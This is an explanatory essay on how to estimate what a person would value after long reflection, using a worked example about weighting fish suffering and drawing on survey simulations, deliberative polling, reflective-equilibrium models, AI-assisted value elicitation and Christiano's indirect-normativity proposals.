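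Althaus's simulated public was less conservative than the real one on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on morality and the limits of government. The economist Bryan Caplan found similar effects in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), using education as a proxy for knowledge. Votes seem harder to shift than opinions on single issues. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that when Larry Bartels simulated six American presidential elections with fully informed voters, the actual winner still won every time. Similar studies found that the outcome would probably have changed in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones, where voters had more parties to choose from.

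### What the simulation keeps fixed

Before researchers can estimate what Dana would think if she knew more, they have to decide which of her characteristics to hold constant. If they hold nothing constant, they get the average effect of knowledge on everybody, which has little to do with her. If they hold all her attitudes constant, they rule out any effect in advance, because those attitudes include the opinion that might change. Ahlstrom-Vij's compromise is to hold constant demographic characteristics and a few broad commitments, such as party and religion, but not dispositions that predict political opinions very closely.

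He tries this on Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The British Election Study interviewed 2,194 people in 2017, and his model uses the 1,467 who gave complete answers. In the sample, 49.4% of voters had chosen Remain. When he sets everyone's knowledge to the maximum, the figure rises to 54.5%, an effect of 5.1 points. When he no longer holds party and union membership constant, the effect grows to 6.3 points. When he holds them constant again and adds a measure of authoritarian attitudes, based on questions about traditional values, the death penalty and stiffer sentences, it shrinks to 2.5 points.

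Ahlstrom-Vij finds it reassuring that all three versions move towards Remain, but the largest effect is two and a half times the smallest. Which one to believe depends on how authoritarian attitudes and knowledge are connected. If these attitudes lead people both to learn less about politics and to vote Leave, researchers should hold them constant, and the smallest effect is nearer the truth. If learning about politics weakens the attitudes, that weakening is part of knowledge's effect, and holding the attitudes constant leaves it out. Ahlstrom-Vij favours the second explanation and cites research on how a person's surroundings can activate an authoritarian predisposition or leave it dormant. Data from a survey that interviews each person once fit both explanations equally well.

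Dana would face the same choice about her conviction that simpler minds matter less. People who keep this conviction as they learn about fish may hardly change how much weight they give fish. But if learning about fish tends to weaken the conviction, a comparison limited to people who still hold it would leave out the people whose minds changed most.

### What the test measures

In the referendum model, a fully informed person is someone with the highest score on four quiz questions about politics. The survey had six, but Ahlstrom-Vij dropped two as too easy. He argues that short tests measure political knowledge better than they appear to, because someone who can name several foreign leaders has probably learned the names by following politics, and will know many more useful things. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter found that scores on even five-question tests agree fairly well with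 interviewers' impressions of how informed people are. They also found that people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others.

General knowledge is still a poor substitute for the particular facts that bear on an opinion. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, found that specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or falling and how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, had a significant influence on Americans' political judgements. Measures of general knowledge did not adequately capture this influence. Any test Dana uses should therefore cover the facts on her own list, since someone could know a lot about fish anatomy without having heard of the painkiller experiment.

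People with high scores may also have absorbed somebody's opinions along with the facts. The political scientist John Zaller found that politically aware people are the best at rejecting messages that clash with their ideology, so a critic could say that the simulation only makes every voter a better partisan. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that informed people rely on experts and politicians who share their fundamental values, and end up with positions that express those values more coherently. This is a reasonable answer if the experts on each side have their facts right. Dana can't assume they do, because many people who know a lot about fish may have learned it from campaigners or the fishing industry.

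### Traits that cause both knowledge and opinion

The most serious weakness of the method is that something researchers did not measure may cause both the knowledge and the opinion. Suppose that facts about fish have no effect whatever on anybody's support for the stunning law. Among people who are fond of animals, 80% support it, and among everyone else 30% do. People who are fond of animals also read more about them, so they make up 86% of those who score 10 on the test and only 20% of those who score 3. Support among the high scorers is then

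0.86 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.3 = 0.73,

and among the low scorers it is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40.

These are the same percentages as in the first model, so a researcher who had not asked about fondness for animals would predict that learning the facts would raise Dana's chance of supporting the law from 40% to 73%. In this model, though, learning the facts would not change her chance, which would be 80% or 30%, depending on whether she is fond of animals.

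The philosopher David Estlund worried that, in models that use education to represent knowledge, educated people may share biases that nobody has thought to measure. He considers it reasonable for citizens to suspect this. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that the worry applies to any measure of knowledge, including test scores. He replies that if critics can name the missing trait, researchers can add it and build a better model. If they cannot, they are in effect demanding certainty that nothing is missing, which no existing electoral system could provide, since low turnout, technical faults or the drawing of district boundaries may always distort a result.

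The reply is stronger as a defence of a voting system than of a forecast. Voters have to use some system, and an imperfect one may be legitimate. But Dana needs to know how large the error could be, and in the animal lovers example the error accounts for the entire effect. Adding more traits also helps only up to a point, because some of them, like authoritarian attitudes, may change as people learn.

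Randomised experiments deal with the problem more directly. If researchers choose at random which respondents to tell about the painkiller experiment, people who are fond of animals will be about equally common in both groups, as will people with any trait the researchers didn't think of. A clear difference in opinion afterwards is very likely to come from the information. Gilens used such experiments alongside ordinary surveys. These experiments show how one fact affects people within a single interview, but not how studying a subject for a year would affect them.

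### Informing a random sample

In deliberative polling, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample, bring the participants together for a few days with balanced information, and then repeat the survey.

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe a poll called America in One Room in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States gathered in Dallas for a long weekend, and all but three stayed to the end. They discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and read briefing materials that experts with opposing views had checked for balance. They met in moderated groups of about 13, agreed on questions, and put them to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. They never voted or tried to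 reach a consensus, and they gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions without reading the materials or joining the discussions.

Some opinions changed a great deal. Before the weekend, 65% of the Republicans wanted the country to accept fewer refugees, and afterwards 34% did. Support among Democrats for a government savings bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%. Fishkin and colleagues found that the two parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals on which they had started out sharply opposed. The control group's opinions hardly changed, so news events and the effect of answering the same questions twice cannot explain much of these changes.

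Information alone may not have been enough to change opinions. According to Fishkin and colleagues, earlier polls that tested the parts separately found little or no change among people who only received information. The discussions may have made participants weigh arguments they would otherwise have skimmed, but they also made people like each other more. On a warmth scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' feelings towards Republicans rose by 13 points over the weekend, and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats rose by 14. Although confidential questionnaires remove the pressure to agree in public, some participants may have changed their opinions because they had grown fond of somebody who disagreed with them.

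Althaus makes a different objection, that a few days is too short. Well-informed people use earlier knowledge and habits of thought to make sense of anything new, and both take longer than a weekend to acquire. His simulation uses people who have had years to acquire them, but we don't know what else sets those people apart. Deliberative polling reduces that problem, but it measures the effect of much less learning.

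The changes in opinion mostly faded. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined each participant's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Average score of participants | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
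| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The remaining effect on the overall score seems to disappear when compared with the control group's changes over the same ten months. Fishkin and colleagues do not think this undermines the poll as a way of consulting the public, because the poll is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh.

Someone estimating idealised values must decide which column of the table is closest to them. If the participants drifted back because they forgot the arguments, the scores just after the weekend are better evidence, since a person in an ideal reflection procedure would still have access to those arguments. If the new opinions depended on the hotel, the moderators and the pleasant company, the later scores may be the better guide. But the participants had spent those ten months in a bitter election campaign, which is not an ideal environment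 for reflection either.

Their voting intentions differed from the control group's for longer. A year after the weekend, they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The raw difference exaggerates the weekend's effect, because the participants were already somewhat more liberal and more educated on average before any discussion. After controlling for such differences, Fishkin and colleagues estimate that changes of opinion over the weekend made participants about two points more likely to intend to vote for Biden.

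### What philosophers' disagreement implies for one person

Many professional philosophers have thought about moral questions for decades. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. One question was about three theories in normative ethics, the study of what makes actions right or wrong. Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes. Deontologists hold that some actions are wrong even when they would lead to better outcomes, and virtue ethicists start from the character of a good person. No theory had majority support.

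This is good evidence that a career in philosophy does not bring people to the same moral theory. It is weaker evidence about whether they would agree after a thousand years in better conditions. Dana should at least distrust any feeling that all careful thinkers would end up where she expects to. But she shouldn't conclude that the weight she gives fish is equally unsettled, because a consequentialist and a deontologist can agree on how bad a fish's suffering is while disagreeing about what anyone may do to prevent it.

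Dana may still have a definite endpoint of her own, even though philosophers disagree. In the notation *w* = *R*(*p*, *s*), philosophers differ both in who they are, *p*, and in the circumstances of their reflection, *s*. Perhaps they disagree because they started with different convictions, and each would reach their own theory again however often they repeated their career. Somebody who knew Dana well enough could then forecast her theory despite the disagreement. Or perhaps they disagree because of who happened to teach them at twenty, in which case Dana's own runs could end as far apart as the philosophers do.

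One round of answers cannot separate these explanations. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) found that philosophers' views are related to their demographic characteristics, but a link with nationality, for example, could reflect the convictions people grew up with or the department where they happened to study. Philosophers are also an unusual group to compare Dana with, because they chose to spend their lives on abstract argument and most of those who answered came from North America, Europe and Australasia, as Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe* notes.

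To get from a group to one person, Dana needs to know what the people who reached each conclusion were like before they started. Suppose she finds a survey of donors who resemble her in age, income and education and have studied fish for years. Of these donors, 60% give a fish's suffering no weight and 40% give it 0.1, for an average of 0.04. She could adopt the average, but she knows something more about herself. She believes that an animal can suffer without being aware of itself as an individual. Among the donors who ended at 0.1, 80% had believed this before they began to study, compared with 20% of those who ended at zero. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she would end at 0.1 is

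(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73,

which raises her estimate to about 0.073. She can repeat the step for other things she knows about herself, although she will soon run out of donors who match her on all of them. Language models that imitate individuals are one way of using many more details about a person at once.

It matters that she asked what the donors believed before they studied fish. If she had asked what they believe now, she would have learned which opinions go together after people study fish, and some donors may have adopted this one only because of what they learned.

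Her own reading had given her an estimate of 0.09, which is close to 0.073, and her money is better spent on the trout at either figure. The agreement is weaker evidence if the donors formed their views by reading about the same painkiller experiment, because she would then be counting that experiment twice.

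## Structured moral reflection

Dana's reading and the survey of donors both suggest that she would care more about fish if she knew more, but neither explains why she gives a fish's pain only a tenth of the weight of equal human pain when she assumes that the fish feels it. She thought no harder about the 0.1 than about the 0.005, and more facts about nerves will not show whether the 0.1 fits her other moral convictions.

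Philosophers usually check moral views by seeking reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's judgements about cases and general principles fit together after mutual adjustment. The term refers to both the state and the method of reaching it. The idea goes back to Nelson Goodman and John Rawls.

### From cases to principles and back

A person using the method first collects moral judgements they hold with confidence, leaving out any they made in a rush or that suit their interests. They look for principles that would explain these judgements and notice where a principle implies something they reject. They then remove the conflict by changing either the principle or the judgement, whichever they find easier to give up. In the "wide" version of the method, they also consider background theories, for instance about psychology, which can make one principle more credible than another.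 Each change may create new conflicts, so they repeat the process until nothing needs changing.

The starting judgements can be general as well as about particular cases. Rawls, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, says that people have considered judgements at every level of generality, including first principles. Dana could begin with a conviction as broad as "it is wrong to ignore suffering because it is silent".

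For her first round, she writes down three judgements: a newborn's pain counts as much as equally bad pain in an adult human, a dog's counts as much too, and a fish's counts a tenth as much. The simplest principle that explains her views on newborns and dogs is that equal pain counts equally, whoever feels it. But this principle also gives fish a weight of 1, rather than her 0.1.

She tries changing the principle so that pain counts less in simpler minds. That fits her judgement about the fish, but a newborn's mind is simple too, and she refuses to discount a newborn's pain. Next she tries counting equal pain equally among mammals and for less in other animals. That fits all three judgements, but her only reason to believe it is that it fits. If a friend who disliked dogs drew the line at primates instead, she would not know how to answer him.

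She then tries keeping the principle and raising the weight to 1. This seems absurd to her until she considers a theory about pain. Suppose that much of what makes human pain bad is the dread before it and the frightened thoughts that come with it. A hooked fish would then suffer less than a person with a similar wound, and her 0.1 may have been a guess about how much pain the fish is in, not about how much equal pain counts. To separate the two, she imagines a fish whose pain really is as bad as a person's. Some of her reluctance to count it equally disappears, but not all of it. (If she settles on this view, she will have to allow for the fish's smaller pain when she works out how much good each gift does. The comparison with the trout assumed that every individual gains equally.)

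One evening's work has not brought her to an equilibrium, but it has given her evidence about where a longer run might end. She gives a 30% chance to ending with the principle, and therefore with a conditional weight of 1, and a 70% chance to keeping 0.1. After the painkiller experiment she thinks it 90% likely that fish feel pain, so

E[*w*] = 0.9 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.9 × 0.37 ≈ 0.33.

Her estimate is now almost four times the 0.09 she had after her reading, even though she still expects to keep the low weight. Most of the increase comes from a principle she only half believes, so how she decides which side of a conflict to revise matters a great deal.

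### A score for coherence

Descriptions of reflective equilibrium rarely give rules for that decision. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model that does. It starts from a fixed list of sentences about a topic and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. A theory is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles, and its content is everything that follows from them, including the principles themselves. The model gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

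score = *a* × account + *b* × systematicity + *c* × faithfulness,

where the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. Each of the three measures is at most 1.

Account measures how well the theory matches the person's commitments. It equals 1 − (*D*/*N*)², where *D* is the total penalty and *N* is the number of sentences on the list, not counting their negations. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to *D*. Each sentence that the theory implies but on which the person has no view adds 0.3.

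A theory scores higher on systematicity when it derives more from fewer principles. Systematicity equals 1 − ((*P* − 1)/*M*)², where *P* is the number of principles and *M* is the number of sentences in the theory's content.

Faithfulness measures how closely the person has kept to their starting judgements. It equals 1 − (*L*/*N*)², where *L* is the number of starting judgements they have dropped or reversed. Adding new commitments does not lower it.

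Dana is considering the claim that equal pain counts equally, whoever feels it. This implies that a newborn's pain counts as much as an adult's, and that a dog's pain and a fish's pain each count as much as a human's. She initially accepts the implications about newborns and dogs but rejects the one about fish.

She cannot get a perfect score of 1, but she can choose where to lose points. If she adopts the principle and reverses her judgement about fish, she gives up one starting judgement out of four sentences, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375 and she loses *c*/16. If she adopts the principle but goes on discounting fish, her theory contradicts one commitment, so she loses *a*/16. If she rejects the principle and treats her three judgements as separate rules, she has three principles and a content of four sentences, so systematicity falls to 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75 and she loses *b*/4. Every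 other combination on this list does worse than at least one of these, so which is best depends on the weights.

| Weights for account, systematicity, faithfulness | Loss from raising the fish's weight | Loss from keeping both principle and exception | Loss from three separate rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | **0.006** | 0.022 | 0.138 |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.031 | **0.013** | 0.075 |
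| 0.45, 0.05, 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.028 | **0.013** |

Beisbart and colleagues used the top row's weights in their main examples. With those weights, Dana should raise the fish's weight to 1. With the middle row's weights, she does best by accepting a contradiction between her theory and her commitments. Beisbart and colleagues would not call that a reflective equilibrium, because they also require the two to be consistent. With the bottom row's weights, she keeps her low figure for fish and gives up on having a general principle.

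### Revising one side at a time

The model includes a procedure for improving on a starting point, since people do not survey every combination of commitments and theory at once. The person holds their commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score, then holds that theory fixed and picks the best commitments. They repeat these steps until neither changes anything.

Dana begins with her three judgements and no view on the principle. With weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, the principle has a penalty of 0.037 and the three separate rules have a penalty of 0.139, so she adopts the principle. She then reconsiders her commitments. Keeping the exception for fish has a penalty of 0.022 and reversing it has a penalty of 0.006, so she reverses it and accepts the principle as one of her commitments. Another pass changes nothing, so she stops.

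The procedure can also stop too early. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. At the first step, the loss is now 0.053 with the three separate rules and 0.063 with the principle, so she chooses the rules, and then rejects the principle because it conflicts with them. She ends with a loss of 0.05. Adopting the principle and reversing her judgement about fish together would reduce it to 0.0125, but she never considers changing both at once, and either change alone would increase her loss. People probably get stuck like this too. Someone who tests each new principle against all their present judgements may reject one they would gladly have accepted along with its consequences.

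### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops. No step can lower the score, and a finite list allows only finitely many combinations, so the person cannot keep improving for ever or cycle through the same combinations.

They also ran it on a computer with a list of seven sentences, two of which were rival principles that each implied several others. In one example, the starting commitments contradicted each other, and the procedure fixed this by dropping the sentence that fitted worst with the rest. They then tried 500 random sets of starting commitments, and 95% of the runs ended at the highest score available. In another 500 runs, they kept four of the original examples and varied the weights at random, and 88% ended at the highest score. Three quarters of the best endpoints in the first batch, and 65% in the second, met the strictest standard,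 under which the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

One of their examples has two equally good endpoints. The starting commitments support the rival principles equally, so the procedure breaks the tie at random. In the notation *w* = *R*(*p*, *s*), the same person *p* reaches different endpoints because the circumstances *s* differ. Dana's convictions could contain a tie like this, and she would see no sign of it if she ran the procedure only once.

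Tests on short lists of sentences may make the method look more dependable than it is. The *Summary* of a later technical report describes tests of four versions of the model on lists of 12 to 18 sentences. Versions that change only one sentence at a time, as a person might, reached the best endpoint less often as the list grew. Real arguments need even longer lists. One reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on the trolley problem, the question of when someone may let a runaway trolley kill one person to save five, uses 25 sentences. For that list, a program that compared every possible set of commitments would have to consider about 850 billion at each step.

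Changing the weights had the effect Dana's table suggests. In versions of the model with a simpler, linear score, theory and commitments always match perfectly at the best endpoint if account has more weight than faithfulness. If faithfulness has more weight, the person always keeps every starting judgement. Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, because it lets people keep the prejudices they began with. Beisbart and colleagues answer that this depends on the weights. They leave open whether the method itself requires particular weights, whether the right ones vary with the topic, or whether people may choose their own. The weight Dana gives to faithfulness expresses as a number where she falls on Gloor's scale from conservative to open-minded strategies, and she has to choose it before she can calculate anything.

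She also has to decide which principles belong on the list. The model counts principles but does not measure how contrived each one is. If she added her rule that equal pain counts equally among mammals and for less in fish, that rule alone would imply all her judgements, and she would score a perfect 1 whatever the weights. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles off the list. To do that, she would have to recognise for herself that the rule is contrived.

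Other people's equilibria may not help her much. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a different model, in which every individual is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but it is still surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a small number of them.

### Whether more thought pushes judgements in one direction

If longer reflection reliably moved moral judgements in one direction, Dana could adjust her figure without doing all of it. The psychologist Joshua Greene holds that quick, emotional responses produce judgements that some acts are forbidden whatever good they would do, while slower, controlled thought produces utilitarian judgements, which aim at the greatest total good. Someone who believed this could expect a thousand years of thought to weaken Dana's gut reaction to fish and strengthen whatever view lets her add up pain.

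Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, tested the theory by putting people in a reflective frame of mind. In their first experiment, participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test before answering moral dilemmas. The test consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as working out the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Taking the test first increased the number of utilitarian answers, and people who scored higher on the test gave more of these answers.

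FORRT's replication database lists two attempts to repeat the result from *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, and both failed. In the later attempt, by Boyce and colleagues in 2023, participants who saw the puzzles first did not give more utilitarian answers. The original paper also found that people who are reflective by temperament tend to be more utilitarian, but Dana could not infer from that correlation what happens when one person thinks for longer.

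Other researchers have limited the time people have to think. If Greene is right, people in a hurry should reject harmful trade-offs more often. The lecture *Mixed Evidence for a Dual-Process Theory of Ethical Cognition* compares four such studies, whose results conflict. In 2011, Suter and Hertwig gave some participants at most eight seconds to read and answer a question. These participants were more likely than those without a time limit to reject harming one person as a means of saving others. Bago and De Neys found no such effect in 2019. Gawronski and colleagues found one in 2017, but it disappeared once they separated obedience to a moral rule from a general preference for doing nothing. In 2020, Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo found the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts.

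Asking people for reasons may have a different effect from giving them time. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, but not to consequences. Their preference for acting or not acting stayed the same. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if careful thought favoured utilitarian answers.

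Dana therefore has no general correction to apply. These studies also compare seconds of thought with minutes, and mostly concern whether to harm one person to help several. She can learn little from them about how years of thought would affect a judgement about fish.

### Changing the order and arguing the other side

A person who works towards reflective equilibrium has to consider cases in some order, and the order can affect the answers. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether professional philosophers are less prone to this order effect than other people. They gave philosophers and two comparison groups hypothetical scenarios in different orders. The scenarios concerned three disputed distinctions: between causing harm as a means and causing it as a side effect, between acting and failing to act, and between two equally careless people, only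 one of whom has the bad luck to hurt somebody. The order affected all three groups to a similar degree.

The philosophers then said whether they accepted general principles related to the scenarios, and the order of the scenarios substantially influenced those answers too. In reflective equilibrium, people are supposed to use principles to find mistakes in their judgments about cases. If the order shifts both their judgments and the principles they accept in the same direction, the two can be fully consistent and still share the same mistake.

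Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, looked for something that would protect people's moral judgments from the effects of order and wording. They used versions of the trolley problem and a scenario about a deadly disease in which the same options can be described as either lives saved or deaths. Order and wording affected philosophers at least as much as academics from other fields. The effects were no smaller when participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider variants of the scenario and other ways of describing it. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed that order influences moral philosophers, even after controlling for their expertise and familiarity with the cases.

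Mentally correcting for the effect of order is therefore unlikely to help Dana much. She can measure the effect instead, by going through the cases in different orders on different days without looking at her earlier answers. Suppose she starts with a chimpanzee, works down through a dog and a hen, and gives the fish 0.3. Two weeks later, she starts with a wasp, works up, and gives the fish 0.03. She can't be confident in either figure, so she should not defend either against a principle she finds plausible. If both orders had produced about 0.1, she would have better grounds for counting that figure among her starting judgements. She still would not know that it was right, because other influences could have been the same on both days.

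Arguing the opposing side can also help a person find principles they had not considered. In the formal model, a person can never accept a principle missing from the initial list, and a real person is unlikely to adopt one that never occurred to them. Dana could spend one evening writing the best case she can for giving fish a weight of 1, and another writing the best case for giving them almost no weight, trying each time to satisfy someone who holds that view. She may find an argument she had missed, or discover that the case for a low weight depends on a claim about fish that she can look up. She should write both essays, since people can talk themselves into whatever they have just argued.

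### Talking it through with a language model

A language model can ask a person what she means and suggest things she has overlooked, as a friend might. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) developed this kind of dialogue so that AI systems could learn individual users' values.

The person sees a few examples of a system's behaviour and explains what is good or bad about each one. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others to consider. The person says why these do or do not matter, and can judge the examples again if their view has changed. The person then judges the example for which the model's prediction is least certain. Finally, the model uses the whole conversation to predict the person's verdicts on new examples.

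In the first of two studies, 21 participants judged whether a simulated farmer picking apples on a small grid was behaving respectfully towards its neighbours. In the second, 9 participants said which people a self-driving car should put at risk in an unavoidable accident. Blair and colleagues compared their system with a version that collected explanations but left out the reflective exchange.

| Accuracy in predicting each participant's own verdicts | With reflective dialogue | Without it |
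|---|---|---|
| Respectful farming (21 people) | 68% | 59% |
| Self-driving cars (9 people) | 65% | 53% |

The farming figures weight respectful and disrespectful examples equally, so guessing would score about 50%. The second study was small, so its gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 27 percentage points. A simple neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own verdicts on the car dilemmas also reached 79%, although the dialogue needed only six examples. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those now available.

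The dialogue seems to have helped people express their views more than it changed them. Only 7 of the 21 participants in the farming study went back to rejudge the examples, as did only 1 of the 9 in the other study. Blair and colleagues note that their system outperformed the comparison even for people whose opinions stayed the same. In interviews, however, several participants in the farming study said that the system's suggestions led them to revise what they counted as respectful.

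For Dana, the two effects have different value. A model might tell her that she seems to give less weight to animals that make no sound. If she recognises this as true, she has learned something about her present values. If it makes her want to stop, she may have taken a small step towards her endpoint. The accuracy figures can't show whether such a step is an improvement, because they measure how well the model predicted verdicts that participants gave just after a conversation of about 15 minutes, not after long reflection.

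Some psychologists doubt that people have settled values for such a system to find. In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) criticise proposals for software that would take a user's moral commitments as input and advise on what follows from them. They argue that people construct their moral preferences to suit the situation, and that there is no unbiased moment at which users could enter their "true" values. This is a serious problem for software that asks once and treats the answer as fixed. Someone estimating idealised values can accept that a person's answers vary from day to day and still ask what the person would settle on after thinking about the variation. But if Liu and colleagues are right, even that answer may depend on the setting in which the person gives it.

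### When the conversation itself moves the answer

A conversation can change what people say they value without anyone trying to change it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 200 American adults. In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and filled in part of a questionnaire about their own values. One person who had posted was deciding whether to take a better job in another city when their partner preferred to stay.

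Nobody used AI in the first or third round. In the second, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. Rahman and colleagues instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend a decision or promote any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed, AI-generated summary of considerations about the same dilemma and could not reply to it.

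The questionnaire measured how much people prioritised personal interests, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. Ratings ran from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues calculated each group's change since the first round and subtracted the change in the group that only read the summary.

| Shift towards personal interests, compared with reading a summary | Just after the conversation | After the next task |
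|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini groups | 0.31 to 0.43 points | −0.06 to 0.08 points |

Just after the conversation, the shifts were 0.37 to 0.51 of a standard deviation, about as large as those in experiments designed to change people's values. By the third round, none of the groups differed reliably from the comparison group. The shifts came mainly from higher ratings for personal success and status. Ratings of concern for others hardly fell, so people had not simply become more selfish. How much participants liked the model did not predict how far they shifted.

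The experiment does not show why the conversations changed people's views. Participants who talked to a model spent almost four minutes longer on the second round than those who read the summary, and they had to put their thoughts into words. Discussing the dilemma with a human stranger might have had the same effect. Rahman and colleagues also mention earlier research in which people who adapted a message to an audience later judged its subject in line with what they had written. Writing advice may therefore have reinforced whatever the conversation brought to mind.

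The effect faded in participants who each had only one short conversation, about someone else's problem. It could last longer for Dana if she has repeated conversations about her own values. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot changed people's moral judgements for two weeks when the chatbot was instructed to do so, while neutral chats had no effect.

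A shift that disappears by the next task is poor evidence about what someone would value after long reflection, but it is largest just after the person talks to the model, when they write down a conclusion. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring values before the conversation, or again after a delay. Dana can do both. Suppose her conditional weight is 0.1 before she talks to a model, 0.25 immediately afterwards, and 0.1 again a week later. She should not treat the 0.25 as progress towards her endpoint unless she has forgotten the argument that persuaded her. She can check by rereading the conversation and considering the argument on its own, away from the model. If her weight rises again, she has some reason to take the higher figure more seriously.

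## Defining the answer by a simulated person who reflects for longer

Dana is trying to estimate what she would conclude after a thousand years of thought, but she has not specified where she would do the thinking, what help she would have, or whether the person thinking would be Dana as she is today. She could settle these details by describing the reflection so exactly that the description is a computer program. Her idealised weight for fish is then the number the program would print. This gives her a precise quantity to estimate, even if no computer could run the program to the end.

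AI researchers developed the idea because they wanted to give a powerful AI system good goals but did not know how to write those goals down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the approach indirect normativity, which means specifying a goal by describing a process that would identify it. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of defining the goal as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. In *Indirect decision theory*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano applies the approach to his own preferences. He has no formula for how good each possible world is, so he defines a world's goodness as how good he would judge it after an idealised process of reflection.

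### A definite number that nobody can compute

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares such a definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)". That number is either odd or even, but nobody can count far enough to find out which. Mathematicians can still estimate its size. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln *x* of the numbers below a very large number *x* is prime, or here about one in 8.8 × 10^29.

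Dana would like to do the same with her program, by reasoning about what it would probably print. In the discussion of Christiano's post *Formalizing value extrapolation*, one participant points out that an AI whose goal is to follow a program's output does not have to run the program, because it can reason about the likely output.

A definition can be precise and still not allow such reasoning. Another participant imagines a definition that begins with a scan of somebody's brain. Suppose we replace the scan with a cryptographic hash, a short scrambled code computed from it, and add an instruction to recover the scan by trying every possibility. The new definition picks out the same person and the same answer, but someone who had only the formal text could no longer work out anything about that answer, not even that the person would probably oppose torture. The reply in the discussion is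 that an AI could use the models people already have of one another, or ask them. The AI would then have to recognise which people the formal text is about, and the critic doubts that it could. Dana avoids this problem because she already knows a lot about the person in her definition.

### Recovering a person from a recording

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out a full definition of this kind. Its two main parts are a mathematical model of one human being and an idealised computer for that model to use. Christiano thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

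To get the model, researchers would record a real person in great detail, for instance with brain imaging. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, explains that the model is the simplest system that would match the recording. "Simplest" means, roughly, the shortest program. Each program that reproduces the recording gets a weight of 2^(−*L*), where *L* is its length in bits, and all other programs are excluded. Suppose two programs both reproduce everything Dana said and did, but one needs ten extra bits for a special rule about fish. The shorter program gets 2^10, or 1,024, times as much weight.

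The preference for short programs rules out a program that just stores a list of Dana's answers. Such a program would match the data, but it would be about as long as the recording. If the recording is long enough, a program that works the way Dana's mind works will be shorter and, unlike the list, will also respond to questions nobody has asked her yet.

The shortest program may still not be a model of Dana. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) first describes the danger that the universe itself has a short description. The shortest way to reproduce the recording might then be to simulate the whole universe and locate Dana's answers within it. Such a program would match everything she said, but nobody could extract her from it and give her a thousand years in a library. The post also describes the danger that a far more powerful agent could simulate the person and control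 her surroundings, and so decide what the recording shows. An AI-generated abstract of the post concludes that changing the measure of simplicity may fix some of these problems but does not readily solve them all.

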